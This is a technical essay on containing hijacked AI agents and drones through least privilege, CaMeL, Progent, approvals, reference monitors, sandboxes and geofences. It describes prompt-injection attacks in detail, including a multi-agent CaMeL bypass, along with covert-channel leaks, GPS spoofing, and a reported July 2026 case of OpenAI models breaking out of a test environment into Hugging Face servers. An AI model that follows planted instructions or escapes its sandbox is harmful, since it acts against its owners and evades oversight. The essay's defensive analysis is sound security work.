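In these replies, nobody denies that the early prototype lacked the controls, and Luckey's explanation implies that they were available but switched off. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* recommends the opposite default, in which nobody has access until someone grants it. Palantir's reply is about flaws in its own product, not about who could open which data. The replies include no test results, so outsiders cannot tell from them how well the repairs work. Obadal's approach may be faster, but a written record lets an auditor check later whether anyone fixed the problem.

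The stakes have since grown. By August 2026, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army leaders said cybersecurity had shaped the platform.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Willison's lethal trifecta suggests that no session should be allowed to combine untrusted input, private data and outside communication. A session is one continuous run, in which anything the agent has read can affect what it does next.

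Many tasks need only two of the three. An agent that researches a product on the web doesn't need private files, and one that summarises an inbox doesn't need a way to send anything. An agent that sends customers their invoices can work from the company's own records without opening messages from strangers. The rule is more restrictive for tasks that need all three, such as answering a stranger's question from a private file. For these, a person could approve each reply, or the owner could use a design that keeps the stranger's text away from the decision about what to send.

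Splitting a task into sessions does not help if the sessions share notes, because planted instructions can survive in those notes. The owner has to treat the notes as untrusted input too.

Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose a sales agent copies enquiries from the public into a database, and a finance agent that can make payments reads that database. Together they take public input and control money, although neither does both on its own. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations at the design stage.

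### CaMeL

Fixed permissions don't suit language-model agents well, because the agents often discover what a task requires only while doing it. Researchers have therefore designed systems that set an agent's permissions separately for each task. They commonly test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, with malicious instructions planted in material that the agent reads.

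The simplest method is to give the agent only the functions its task uses. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tests this with seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can access). When OpenAI's GPT-4o mini could call every function, about half the attacks in the banking and Slack tasks succeeded. When it was limited to the functions each task used, the hijacked model attempted 2,095 calls to other functions, and the kernel blocked them all. An attacker could still misuse the functions the model was allowed to call.

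CaMeL goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It uses two language models, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague.

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to the colleague.
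2. An interpreter runs the program. It gives the notes to a second model, which has no tools and can only return text.
3. The interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call, it checks the data against the owner's policies, such as a rule that private files may go only to people authorised to read them.

An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the notes.

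Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and ran CaMeL without any policies, so they measured only the effect of separating the models. Across five models, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. Useful work also fell, mostly because some tasks need a step that the agent can identify only after reading something. A CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program, so it can't change its plan at that point as an ordinary agent can.

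Policies make the agent safer but less useful. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the policy checks on. CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 18 of 48 runs of the ordinary tasks, about half as many as without the checks. They also found gaps in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks secrets. When a program leaves a value unchanged because of something secret, the interpreter may not mark that value as secret, even though it can reveal the secret.

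CaMeL also assumes that the user's own request is harmless. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that an attacker might persuade a user to paste in a malicious request. The planning model would then treat it as a genuine instruction.

CaMeL can also fail when agents work in teams, because text that one agent treats as untrusted can reach another as a trusted instruction. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstrations, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, which contains a planted instruction. A coordinating agent puts the resulting summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treats that request as coming from its user, so it follows the planted instruction in it and plans an extra email to an outside address, although every agent is running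 CaMeL correctly.

The fix is to send instructions and data between agents separately and stop the receiving agent's planning model from reading the data. With this change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 66.0 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 73.2 per cent under standard CaMeL and 86.6 per cent with no protection.

### Progent and AgentSandbox

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's tool calls without changing the agent's design. Before seeing any outside data, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the calls that the task should need. A separate program then blocks any call that the policy does not allow. The model can propose changes to the policy as the agent learns more. For example, if the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the new policy may allow messages to that name only.

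By then, the model writing the policy may have read an attacker's text. Progent therefore checks each proposed policy with a solver, a program that settles logical questions by calculation. A new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no call that the current policy blocks. Any other change needs approval. An attacker who deceives the model can reduce the agent's permissions, but cannot expand them unless the approver agrees.

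In Shi and colleagues' main test, the attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent even though the approver accepted every proposal, as a careless user might. Most of the reduction came from the initial policy, which cut the rate to 2.5 per cent when the researchers allowed no changes to it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that malicious text may loosen a policy when Progent updates it. The solver addresses the second problem only if someone examines the changes it holds back.

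AgentSandbox limits what the agent knows as well as what it can do. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a conceptual framework with five parts. A permanent agent keeps the user's personal details and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, a data minimiser selects the details needed and gives them to a temporary agent, which deals with airlines, hotels and other services. A firewall checks everything the temporary agent sends or receives. A response filter checks the temporary agent's results before they reach the permanent agent, and the temporary agent is then deleted.

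Suppose a flight-search tool returns a note with an instruction to pay someone $500. The firewall should block the note because it does not fit the expected format. If a note requesting the user's social security number did get through, the temporary agent would have no number to reveal. The data minimiser relies on prompts to a language model, so it is less dependable than the firewall, whose rules are fixed.

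| Design and model | Source | Attack success, without and with the design | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-4.1 | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 36.1%, 0.5% | 78.4%, 38.1% |
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.5 | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 0.0%, 0.0% | 86.6%, 73.2% |
| Progent, GPT-4o | Shi and colleagues | 39.9%, 1.0% | Little change |
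| AgentSandbox, GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 44.4%, 4.3% | 83.8%, 82.0% |

The undefended attack rate for AgentSandbox is the average of the four rates in Zhang and colleagues' results. The 58.84 per cent given in their text does not match those results.

The results in the table can't be used to rank the designs, because the models and the versions of the benchmark differ. AgentDojo's attacks are also less demanding than those of a persistent human attacker. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without added defences, so on these figures CaMeL reduced its useful work by 13 percentage points and stopped no additional attacks. But people hijacked every model in the Gray Swan contest. CaMeL's protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack, so it should also work against many attacks that nobody has tried yet. That protection is probably worth the lost work for an agent that moves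 money, but probably not for one that only reads public web pages.

### Second approvals

Some actions are too dangerous to leave to one authority, however narrow its permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* recommends using mechanisms that require two keys where feasible, so that one stolen key is not enough to unlock them.

The best-known examples come from nuclear weapons. The US military's two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Many US weapons also have coded locks, known as permissive action links. The crew that holds the weapon cannot arm it without a code from higher command, so stealing the weapon is not enough to use it. A company can apply the same idea to payments by letting an agent prepare them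 while a person keeps the key that releases them.

For software agents, the second authority is usually a person who clicks "approve". In Shi and colleagues' test, no attacks succeeded when a person reviewed Progent's initial policies and every proposed expansion. Only 6 per cent of policy changes needed approval. But someone taking part in a security experiment has more reason to read carefully than a busy employee does.

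Tallam and Miller warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who see too many warnings approve them without reading. They cite earlier work on security fatigue but do not measure the effect in people who supervise agents, so its size remains uncertain. Records from human organisations also suggest that approval can become a formality. The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (DoW OIG, 2026) examined a database that collects information from 437 systems. Of 29 users with special privileges, 26 had received them without accurate and complete request forms. Officials partly blamed staff shortages and high turnover for weak control of access. The audit shows that having an approval procedure does not ensure that requests are properly checked, though it does not show that anyone approved them by habit.

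Asking people for approval less often should reduce fatigue. Tallam and Miller suggest letting agents do low-risk reading without confirmation, asking for a quick confirmation of some changes to the user's own files, and requiring strict approval only for actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. Using a second language model as the approver would avoid fatigue, but that model must not share a control channel with the agent.

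Even an attentive approver can be misled. A hijacked agent might ask for permission to send a report to the company's auditor and then send it to someone else. Approval helps only if the approver sees the action the agent will actually take, through a channel the attacker does not control.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a way to tie an approval to one exact action. Suppose an agent tries to email an invoice to a manager. A trusted gateway records the complete request, including the recipient and the version of the invoice, and computes a code from it with a secret key. The approval applies only to that code. A separate program, the only one that can send email, computes the code again before it acts. If the agent has since changed the recipient, the codes differ and the program does not send the email. It also rejects approvals that have expired or already been used. On AgentDojo,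 SecureClaw reduced attack success on GPT-4o mini from 31.5 to 0.6 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 70.1 to 60.8 per cent.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies a similar method to agents that run commands on a computer. Each approval works once and covers only the exact bytes that will run. In a benchmark of 313 cases, the attack success rate fell from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent, but the system also refused 11.1 per cent of legitimate actions.

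Both methods ensure that the approved action is the one that happens. The person approving it still needs an accurate description of it. That description should come from the program that will carry out the action, not from the agent, and should appear on a device that the agent cannot control. A bank's phone app that shows the payee and the amount meets this standard if the agent has no access to the phone. With a drone, a second officer who looks at the same hijacked control station as the pilot adds little protection, because the attacker can show both of them the same false picture.

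### Authority that the task requires

Least privilege cannot stop an attacker from misusing authority that the task requires. An armed drone must be able to fire, and a pump controller must be able to stop the pumps. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in Progent. If a user asks an agent to choose and buy a product, an attacker may persuade the agent to prefer the attacker's product, and every call the agent makes will be within its permissions.

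Garby and colleagues found a clear example when they tested their own agent, Randori, which tracks the origin of all its data. The attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Reading the file and making the payment were both part of the task. The agent could have refused to act on anything from the file, but then it could not have done the legitimate task. Garby and colleagues note that similar cases arose in tests of other defences, and regard them as a limit of this whole approach.

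Owners can sometimes change the task so it requires less authority. If the user chooses the payee from a list of approved suppliers and the file supplies only the amount, an attacker who replaces the file can no longer redirect the money. A cap on the amount then limits how much the company could overpay an approved supplier.

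## Enforcing limits from outside the agent

A permission limits a hijacked system only if something the attacker does not control enforces it. A rule the system applies to itself, such as an email assistant's standing instruction or a speed limit in a drone's autopilot, stops working once the system is hijacked because the attacker can rewrite it.

Many commercial agents have a second language model review each command before it runs, according to *Tether* (2026), which describes an alternative. The reviewer may share a control channel with the agent, so putting an enforcer in a separate location is not enough.

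### The reference monitor

The requirements for such an enforcer date from a 1972 study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its existing defences surrounded the computer with a barrier and cleared everyone inside to the highest level. They were no use against a malicious user who already had legitimate access. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed checking every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson called this a reference monitor and set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

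1. It must be tamper-proof. If the program can alter the check, the check is worthless.
2. It must always run. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security system and needs the same scrutiny.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed all three. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The owner could have counted the operating system as part of the monitor, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

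Many agent frameworks today have a similar gap. They check each call the agent makes to a tool, such as "send email" or "read file". Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *Kairos*, point out that if the agent can also write and run scripts, the scripts' actions are not checked. The monitor therefore has to be placed at a point that every action must pass through, whatever produced it.

Anderson's design assumes that the computer has already identified each user correctly. That assumption holds for a hijacked agent because its credentials are genuine, so the reference monitor will allow anything the agent has permission to do. The monitor enforces those permissions, but the owner still has to keep them narrow.

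### Which rules a monitor can enforce

There are some rules that no monitor can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider analysed monitors that watch a system's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has information about what the system has done so far, but not about what it will do next or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only rules that meet three conditions. Here, *s* is a complete run of the system and *s*[..*i*] is its first *i* steps.

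- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Later steps cannot repair a violation. If a partial run *t* breaks the rule, so does *t* followed by anything else.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. If *s* breaks the rule, then *s*[..*i*] already breaks it for some *i*.

A monitor can enforce a rule only if any violation happens at a definite moment. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send anything after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether a read has happened. Before the first read it allows sending, and afterwards it halts the program if it tries to send anything. Ordinary access rules, such as "this account may not open the payroll", also meet this condition.

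A monitor can never detect a violation of the rule "a stopped pump must eventually restart", because the pump might still restart however long it has been off. Adding a deadline, as in "a stopped pump must restart within ten minutes", makes a violation detectable, but the monitor also needs a useful response. Halting the pump's controller at the ten-minute mark would not restart the pump, so the monitor would have to start a backup or call someone.

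Rules about what a message reveals are harder to enforce. Suppose an assistant with access to the payroll sends a colleague the words "meeting at three". The message leaks payroll information only if the assistant would have written something else, such as "meeting at four", had the payroll been different, and no one can tell that from a single run. An owner can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after the assistant opens the payroll, but that also blocks harmless messages.

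Even enforceable rules may require a monitor that keeps a record of earlier steps. *Tether* gives the example of a secret that moves through several temporary files before an upload. Each step may look harmless on its own, so the monitor has to track where the data has been. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor whose rules can also depend on which model call produced a message and which approvals came before an action.

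### Leaks through permitted channels

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. Some leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that an outsider can read, but a program that charges for its services could also encode data in the amount of the bill. Or it could vary how heavily it loads the computer, so that a second program could read the data from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last type a covert channel because it was not intended to carry information.

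Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough, but Lampson thought this quite impractical. Instead, the owner can decide exactly what goes into each channel or limit how much information it can carry.

Such a limit is sometimes easy to calculate. Suppose an agent at a water plant reports to an equipment supplier by choosing one of 16 status codes, and a separate gateway sends exactly one code every hour, on the hour. Each code carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so a hijacked agent can leak at most 4 × 24 = 96 bits a day this way. Leaking a 2,000-character document, at 8 bits per character, would take about 167 days, but leaking a 128-bit cryptographic key would take less than two. The restriction therefore protects documents reasonably well, but the owner should still keep keys away from the agent.

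### Holding an action until its purpose is clear

A monitor often has to decide about an action before anyone can tell whether it is harmful. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows an online guide to set up a software project. One step is to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. The guide may come from an attacker, but many legitimate projects use such scripts, so a monitor that always refused would obstruct ordinary work.

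The Kairos system postpones the decision. The agent runs in a microVM, a small simulated computer with its own operating system, and every file change or network request that leaves the microVM passes through a monitor outside it.

1. The owner's policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. The monitor immediately allows or refuses whatever the policy settles.
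2. It holds a doubtful change in a temporary copy that only the agent can see, and the agent carries on working.
3. When the new script runs and tries to send out a private key, the policy refuses the request. A reviewer, which may be a person or a language model, sees this evidence and discards the script.

Some actions can't be delayed. For example, if the agent needs the reply to a network request before it can continue, the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

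On AgentDojo, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. The agent completed 85.1 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7 per cent without the monitor. Refusing every doubtful action was about as secure but reduced task completion to 42.7 per cent. The checks added at most about two milliseconds to each operation, which is negligible next to a language model's response time.

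The 2.7 per cent figure rests on Hempel and colleagues' assumption that the hijacked agent follows the injected instructions but does not deliberately disguise data to hide its origin. An agent under an attacker's full control might disguise data, and text written by the attacker might also mislead the reviewer. In that case Kairos still guarantees that every action goes through the monitor and that a refused action never takes effect, but not that the monitor refuses the right ones.

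### The HACMS helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested isolation on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter nearly ten metres long that can fly itself. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher describes how a red team (professional testers who attack a system with its owner's consent) assessed both aircraft at the start and after each of three 18-month phases. The testers had the documentation and source code, and took part in design meetings.

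Both original aircraft were easy to compromise. The red team could hijack the quadcopter through its unencrypted radio link, among other ways. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team compromised the helicopter within an hour through configuration and memory faults involving other companies' components. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account of the programme's operating-system work, the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose.

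The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer does the flying. The mission computer communicates with the ground, runs the camera and passes commands to the flight computer. Its original software was one large program on the Linux operating system, with no strong barriers between the parts. The engineers rebuilt it in stages:

1. They moved the whole program into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of the seL4 kernel. This added no security by itself but made the later steps possible.
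2. They split the program into separate partitions and allowed only the communication that each one needed.
3. They rewrote the communication, cryptography and mission-management software in a language that prevents common memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own virtual machine, and they assumed that an attacker could take it over.
4. They assessed the security of the whole from the properties of the parts and the links between them.

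The protection depended on seL4 keeping the partitions apart. The kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, few enough for researchers to prove, with a computer checking each step, that the code matches its specification. Further proofs show that no component can gain authority or change data beyond what the system's configuration allows. Another proof covers secrecy but excludes leaks through timing, one of the covert channels that worried Lampson.

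The flight computer still ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such proofs. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

After the rebuild, the red team had six weeks to break in and failed, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. DARPA then gave the team full administrator rights on the camera's partition, as if they had already hijacked it. The team could not get out of the partition or disrupt the rest of the helicopter.

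In February 2017 the team repeated the experiment in flight over Arizona, with people on board. Rogue camera software tried to change the helicopter's route and send it into simulated restricted airspace. A compromised USB device carried a virus meant to spread through the mission computer and disable the camera. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter still operated safely. In its final report, the red team called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack to a degree rarely seen".

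Anderson warned in 1972 that a failed break-in proves little, because the result depends on who tried. The HACMS result is stronger evidence because the proofs explain why the testers failed. But DARPA slightly overstates the result when it describes the testers as mathematically guaranteed to stay in the partition. The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as expected, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the connection between the kernel's proofs and the security of the whole aircraft remained informal.

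Even when isolated, hijacked camera software could send false information through its permitted link, so the mission software had to check what it received.

### A compromised commander

HACMS did not test what happens when an attacker issues the commands. Its designers assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, including one to crash the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues thought it would be a mistake to restrict in advance what a legitimate operator could do with a military drone. If an attacker took over an authorised user's identity, they wrote, "no straightforward mitigation is possible".

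The experiment therefore supports using isolation against a compromised part, such as a camera, but not against a compromised commander. The rebuilt helicopter would reject a forged order, but its verified software would reliably carry out a genuine one from a hijacked ground station.

The design did allow ground stations to have different levels of authority, so that one might operate the camera while another set the route. The team modelled and verified the rules that kept each station to its level. An attacker who stole the camera operator's identity would not gain control of the route.

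*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) addresses the stolen identity more directly. In its threat model, the attacker controls the ground station and some of the drone's onboard software, but not the autopilot. The design adds two defences to PX4 and to ArduPilot, another widely used open-source autopilot. It uses seL4 to separate the networking software from the autopilot, and a monitor called DATUM to check every command from the ground before the autopilot receives it.

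ArduPilot's documentation, for example, says that a drone should not release its parachute while climbing, but earlier researchers found that the autopilot did not enforce this. The DATUM monitor rejects the release command unless the drone's state meets the conditions for release. It can also reject a setting that is within its permitted range but dangerous in combination with other settings. seL4 prevents an attacker on board from sending commands around the monitor, but it would deliver harmful commands intact if DATUM did not check them.

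DATUM caught all three types of attack that Amorim and colleagues tried. Together, the two defences raised the average message delay from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds on ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds on PX4, and used about 46 megabytes of extra memory. Most of the delay on PX4 came from the way messages crossed between the isolated parts, which the researchers expect to improve. They ran everything in simulation, so the figures may differ on a real drone.

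Strict rules can also block a skilled pilot. DATUM would reject a command to release the parachute early, for example, even if the pilot meant to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. A bigger limitation is that these rules check whether a command is safe for the drone, so an order to fly smoothly to the attacker's landing site breaks none of them. DATUM makes it harder for a false commander to wreck a drone, but preventing the drone's misuse would take rules about where it may go and what it may do there. The ground station must not be able to change those rules, or the attacker will use it to change them.

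Amorim and colleagues note that the verified autopilot from HACMS has not been widely used. However, DARPA says it has since applied the programme's tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* acknowledges that the methods need scarce expertise and a larger upfront investment.

*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that the aerospace company Collins ran its existing software for groups of drones unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4. This was also a simulation, and two of the applications ran elsewhere because seL4's support for multiple processor cores was unfinished. The work resembles the first stage of the Little Bird's rebuild, so much of the security benefit should come from the firewall and behaviour monitor that Collins was still planning to add.

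### Sandboxes for software agents

An owner can apply the same principle to a software agent by running it in a sandbox. There are three common types.

A process sandbox lets a program run directly on the owner's computer, but the kernel refuses any request that the sandbox's rules don't allow. A container also gives the program its own set of files and its own view of the network, but the program still uses the computer's kernel. A virtual machine gives the program a simulated computer with its own kernel.

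A general-purpose kernel such as Linux is far too large to satisfy Anderson's third requirement. A serious flaw in it may let an attacker escape from a process sandbox or a container. Escaping from a virtual machine usually also requires a flaw in the software that simulates the computer, which exposes much less code to attack.

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, compare the start-up times of several sandboxes, including their own. The times in the table are approximate.

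| Sandbox | What it isolates | What the owner must trust | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock (process sandbox) | One program's access to files, networks and other programs | The computer's kernel and Sandlock's supervisor | 6 ms |
| Bubblewrap (process sandbox) | One program's view of files and networks | The computer's kernel and Bubblewrap | 30 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights (container) | A program with its own files and network | The computer's kernel and Docker | 300 ms |
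| gVisor (container with an extra kernel) | The same, with a second kernel handling the program's requests | gVisor's kernel and the parts of the computer's kernel it uses | 200 ms |
| Firecracker (microVM) | A simulated computer with its own kernel | Firecracker, the kernel's virtual-machine support and the processor | 100 ms |

Start-up time matters because agents run many short commands. Starting a new sandbox for each of 50 commands adds 0.3 seconds in total with Sandlock (6 ms each) and 15 seconds with Docker (300 ms each). The owner could reuse one container for all 50, but a malicious file left by one command would still be there for the next. After start-up, a database ran at full speed in Sandlock and at about 76 per cent of that speed in Docker. Wang and Zheng ran this test on a single laptop-class processor, and Wang's company develops Sandlock, so owners should measure performance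 on their own workloads.

Sandlock, a process sandbox, splits enforcement between the Linux kernel and a supervisor outside the sandbox. The owner specifies which files a program may read or change and which addresses it may contact. Sandlock gives the fixed rules to the kernel before the program starts. When a decision depends on what the program does while running, such as which address it tries to reach, the kernel pauses the program and passes the decision to the supervisor.

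The pause creates a risk that the program will change its request after the supervisor has approved it. For network connections, the supervisor therefore copies the destination, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. Sandlock refuses any request it cannot check safely.

The supervisor can also tighten the rules partway through a task. For example, an agent may need the internet to install a software package but not to run its tests afterward, so the supervisor can cut off the network when the tests begin. Sandlock can also save the program's file changes separately, so the owner can inspect them before accepting or discarding them.

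Sandlock can run each stage of a task under different limits on files and networks, which helps avoid the lethal trifecta. But it does not check the content that passes between stages, so a hijacked stage can still mislead the next one. The owner also has to divide the task sensibly.

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or contact an address not on the list, and Sandlock behaved correctly in all of them. The checks show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but not how well Sandlock would withstand a skilled attacker. Wang and Zheng explicitly exclude kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM for hostile programs from many different customers.

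That advice also suits an agent whose model is good at finding software flaws, because an attacker who hijacks it gains that skill inside the sandbox. A process sandbox is a reasonable choice for a less capable agent on a programmer's laptop, where the programmer might switch off a slow sandbox. An owner can also use both, with a microVM around the whole agent and a process sandbox around each command.

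### Services the sandbox can reach

Most agents need to contact something outside their sandbox, such as a mail server or a database. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach is evidence that a sandbox is only as secure as the services it lets an agent contact.

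Under a rule in Lampson's 1973 note, the owner of a confined program must also confine any untrusted program it calls. An agent's owner should therefore add every service the sandbox can contact to the inventory of possible takeovers. If the takeover of a service would do unacceptable harm, the owner can remove the connection, replace the service with a read-only copy, or put the service in its own sandbox.

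Approving an address may still allow too much, because one address can serve many customers, including the attacker. Wang and Zheng recommend rules that also specify the site, the page and the type of request, so that an agent could download a document but not upload one. Most web traffic is encrypted, so Sandlock can apply these finer rules only if the owner configures the sandboxed program to let the supervisor decrypt its requests. Otherwise Sandlock can check only where the traffic is going.

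## Limiting where a system can go and what it can physically do

A hijacked drone or pump controller does most of its harm physically, so its owner can also reduce the harm by limiting where the machine can go, how fast it can move or how much it can release. These limits work without anyone having to judge whether an order is genuine. For example, a drone confined to a field can't reach the stadium next to it, whoever is flying it.

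### How a geofence works

A geofence is a boundary that keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area or outside a forbidden one. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, a NASA presentation by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, divides geofencing into four steps: load the limits, navigate within them, identify an approaching violation and act to avoid it. A geofence therefore needs a stored boundary, an estimate of the vehicle's position, a margin that determines how early to act, and an action to take at the edge, such as braking, landing or cutting the motors.

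The margin has to cover the distance the vehicle travels before it stops, plus any error in its position. For a drone that brakes at the edge, it is

margin = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *e*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before braking starts, *a* the braking deceleration and *e* the position error. Suppose a drone flies straight at the boundary at 20 metres per second, reacts after 0.5 seconds, brakes at 4 m/s² and knows its position to within 5 metres. It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before it starts to brake and 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking. With 5 metres for position error, the margin is 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 metres. Speed matters most because the braking distance grows with its square. At 10 m/s the same drone would need only 22.5 metres.

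A fence that cuts the motors needs a different calculation, because the drone keeps moving forward as it falls. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* (Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues) describes how Safeguard, NASA's prototype fence, handles this. Throughout the flight, Safeguard calculates ε, the greatest distance the drone could travel after losing power. If the drone comes within ε of the real boundary, Safeguard can order the end of the flight. It sends a warning earlier, at a distance of ρ × ε, to give the pilot or autopilot a chance to turn back. The operator chooses ρ, which is greater than 1.

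Safety margins for a falling drone can take up much of the usable space. A drone flying at 20 m/s at a height of 120 metres would take about 5 seconds to fall and, without air resistance, would travel about 99 metres forward. In a field 300 metres wide, a 99-metre margin on each side leaves a strip only 102 metres wide down the middle. Flying lower and slower recovers much of the space.

### Who can change the fence and what enforces it

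An owner should ask three questions about any fence: who can rewrite it, where its position data comes from, and what enforces it. Existing fences differ most in their enforcement.

An advisory fence only warns the pilot. The Chinese manufacturer DJI switched to advisory fences in the United States on 13 January 2025, after similar changes in Europe the year before. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would replace its own map data with official US aviation data and show former no-fly zones as "Enhanced Warning Zones". Heise's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* reports that the old fence had blocked flights over places such as airports, power plants and the White House. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports DJI's argument that the operator bears final responsibility and that authorities could now enforce the rules through Remote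 ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position.

That reasoning applies better to careless pilots than to hijacked drones. An attacker can ignore a warning, and Remote ID would lead the police to the drone's registered owner. But the old fence had given owners only limited protection against hijacking. DJI built it to stop ordinary pilots from straying, and approved operators could unlock many of its zones through their accounts. An attacker with such an account might have been able to unlock them too.

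Most fences that do block flights run inside the autopilot. Stevens and Atkins (2016), in *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System*, point out that these fences rely on the same hardware and software as the rest of the flight controls. The fence therefore fails if the autopilot fails or if an attacker controls the autopilot's software. An attacker who can only send commands may also be able to switch the fence off, because many autopilots treat the boundary as an ordinary setting.

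The Safeguard geofence runs on separate hardware with its own position sensors. The operator can set it to signal the pilot, the autopilot or a relay that cuts power to the motors. Only the relay still works after a hijack, because it doesn't depend on the autopilot. The owner also has to protect the boundary data, because Safeguard receives it from a base station before take-off, and an attacker who controls that station could load a boundary that puts the target inside the permitted area. To guard against this, a second person could sign the boundary with a key that the base station doesn't hold, and Safeguard could reject any boundary change during flight.

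| Fence | Attacker sends valid commands | Attacker falsifies satellite signals | Attacker controls the autopilot's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory, such as DJI's US apps since 2025 | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Software inside the autopilot | Works only if commands cannot change the fence | Fails unless another position source exposes the error | Fails |
| Separate hardware with a power cut-off, such as Safeguard | Works if commands cannot change the fence | Fails unless another position source exposes the error | Works if the autopilot cannot change the fence or bypass the relay |

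Dill and colleagues designed Safeguard to protect against faults and mistakes. One of their examples is a Fire Scout, a US military drone helicopter that stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington. They developed the software to NASA's standard for mission-critical systems, which is good evidence that they were careful but doesn't show that the software would withstand an attacker.

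### False satellite positions

A geofence on separate hardware can still fail if it gets its position from the same satellites as the autopilot. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Civilian signals have traditionally carried no proof of origin, so an attacker can broadcast counterfeits, known as spoofing, and mislead both the geofence and the autopilot.

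Suppose an attacker spoofs the drone with the 65-metre margin, so that its computed position drifts back from the boundary by 1 metre per second. After two minutes the error is 120 metres. The fence triggers braking when the computed distance to the boundary is 65 metres, but by then the drone is already 55 metres outside. It travels another 60 metres while braking and stops 115 metres outside the boundary.

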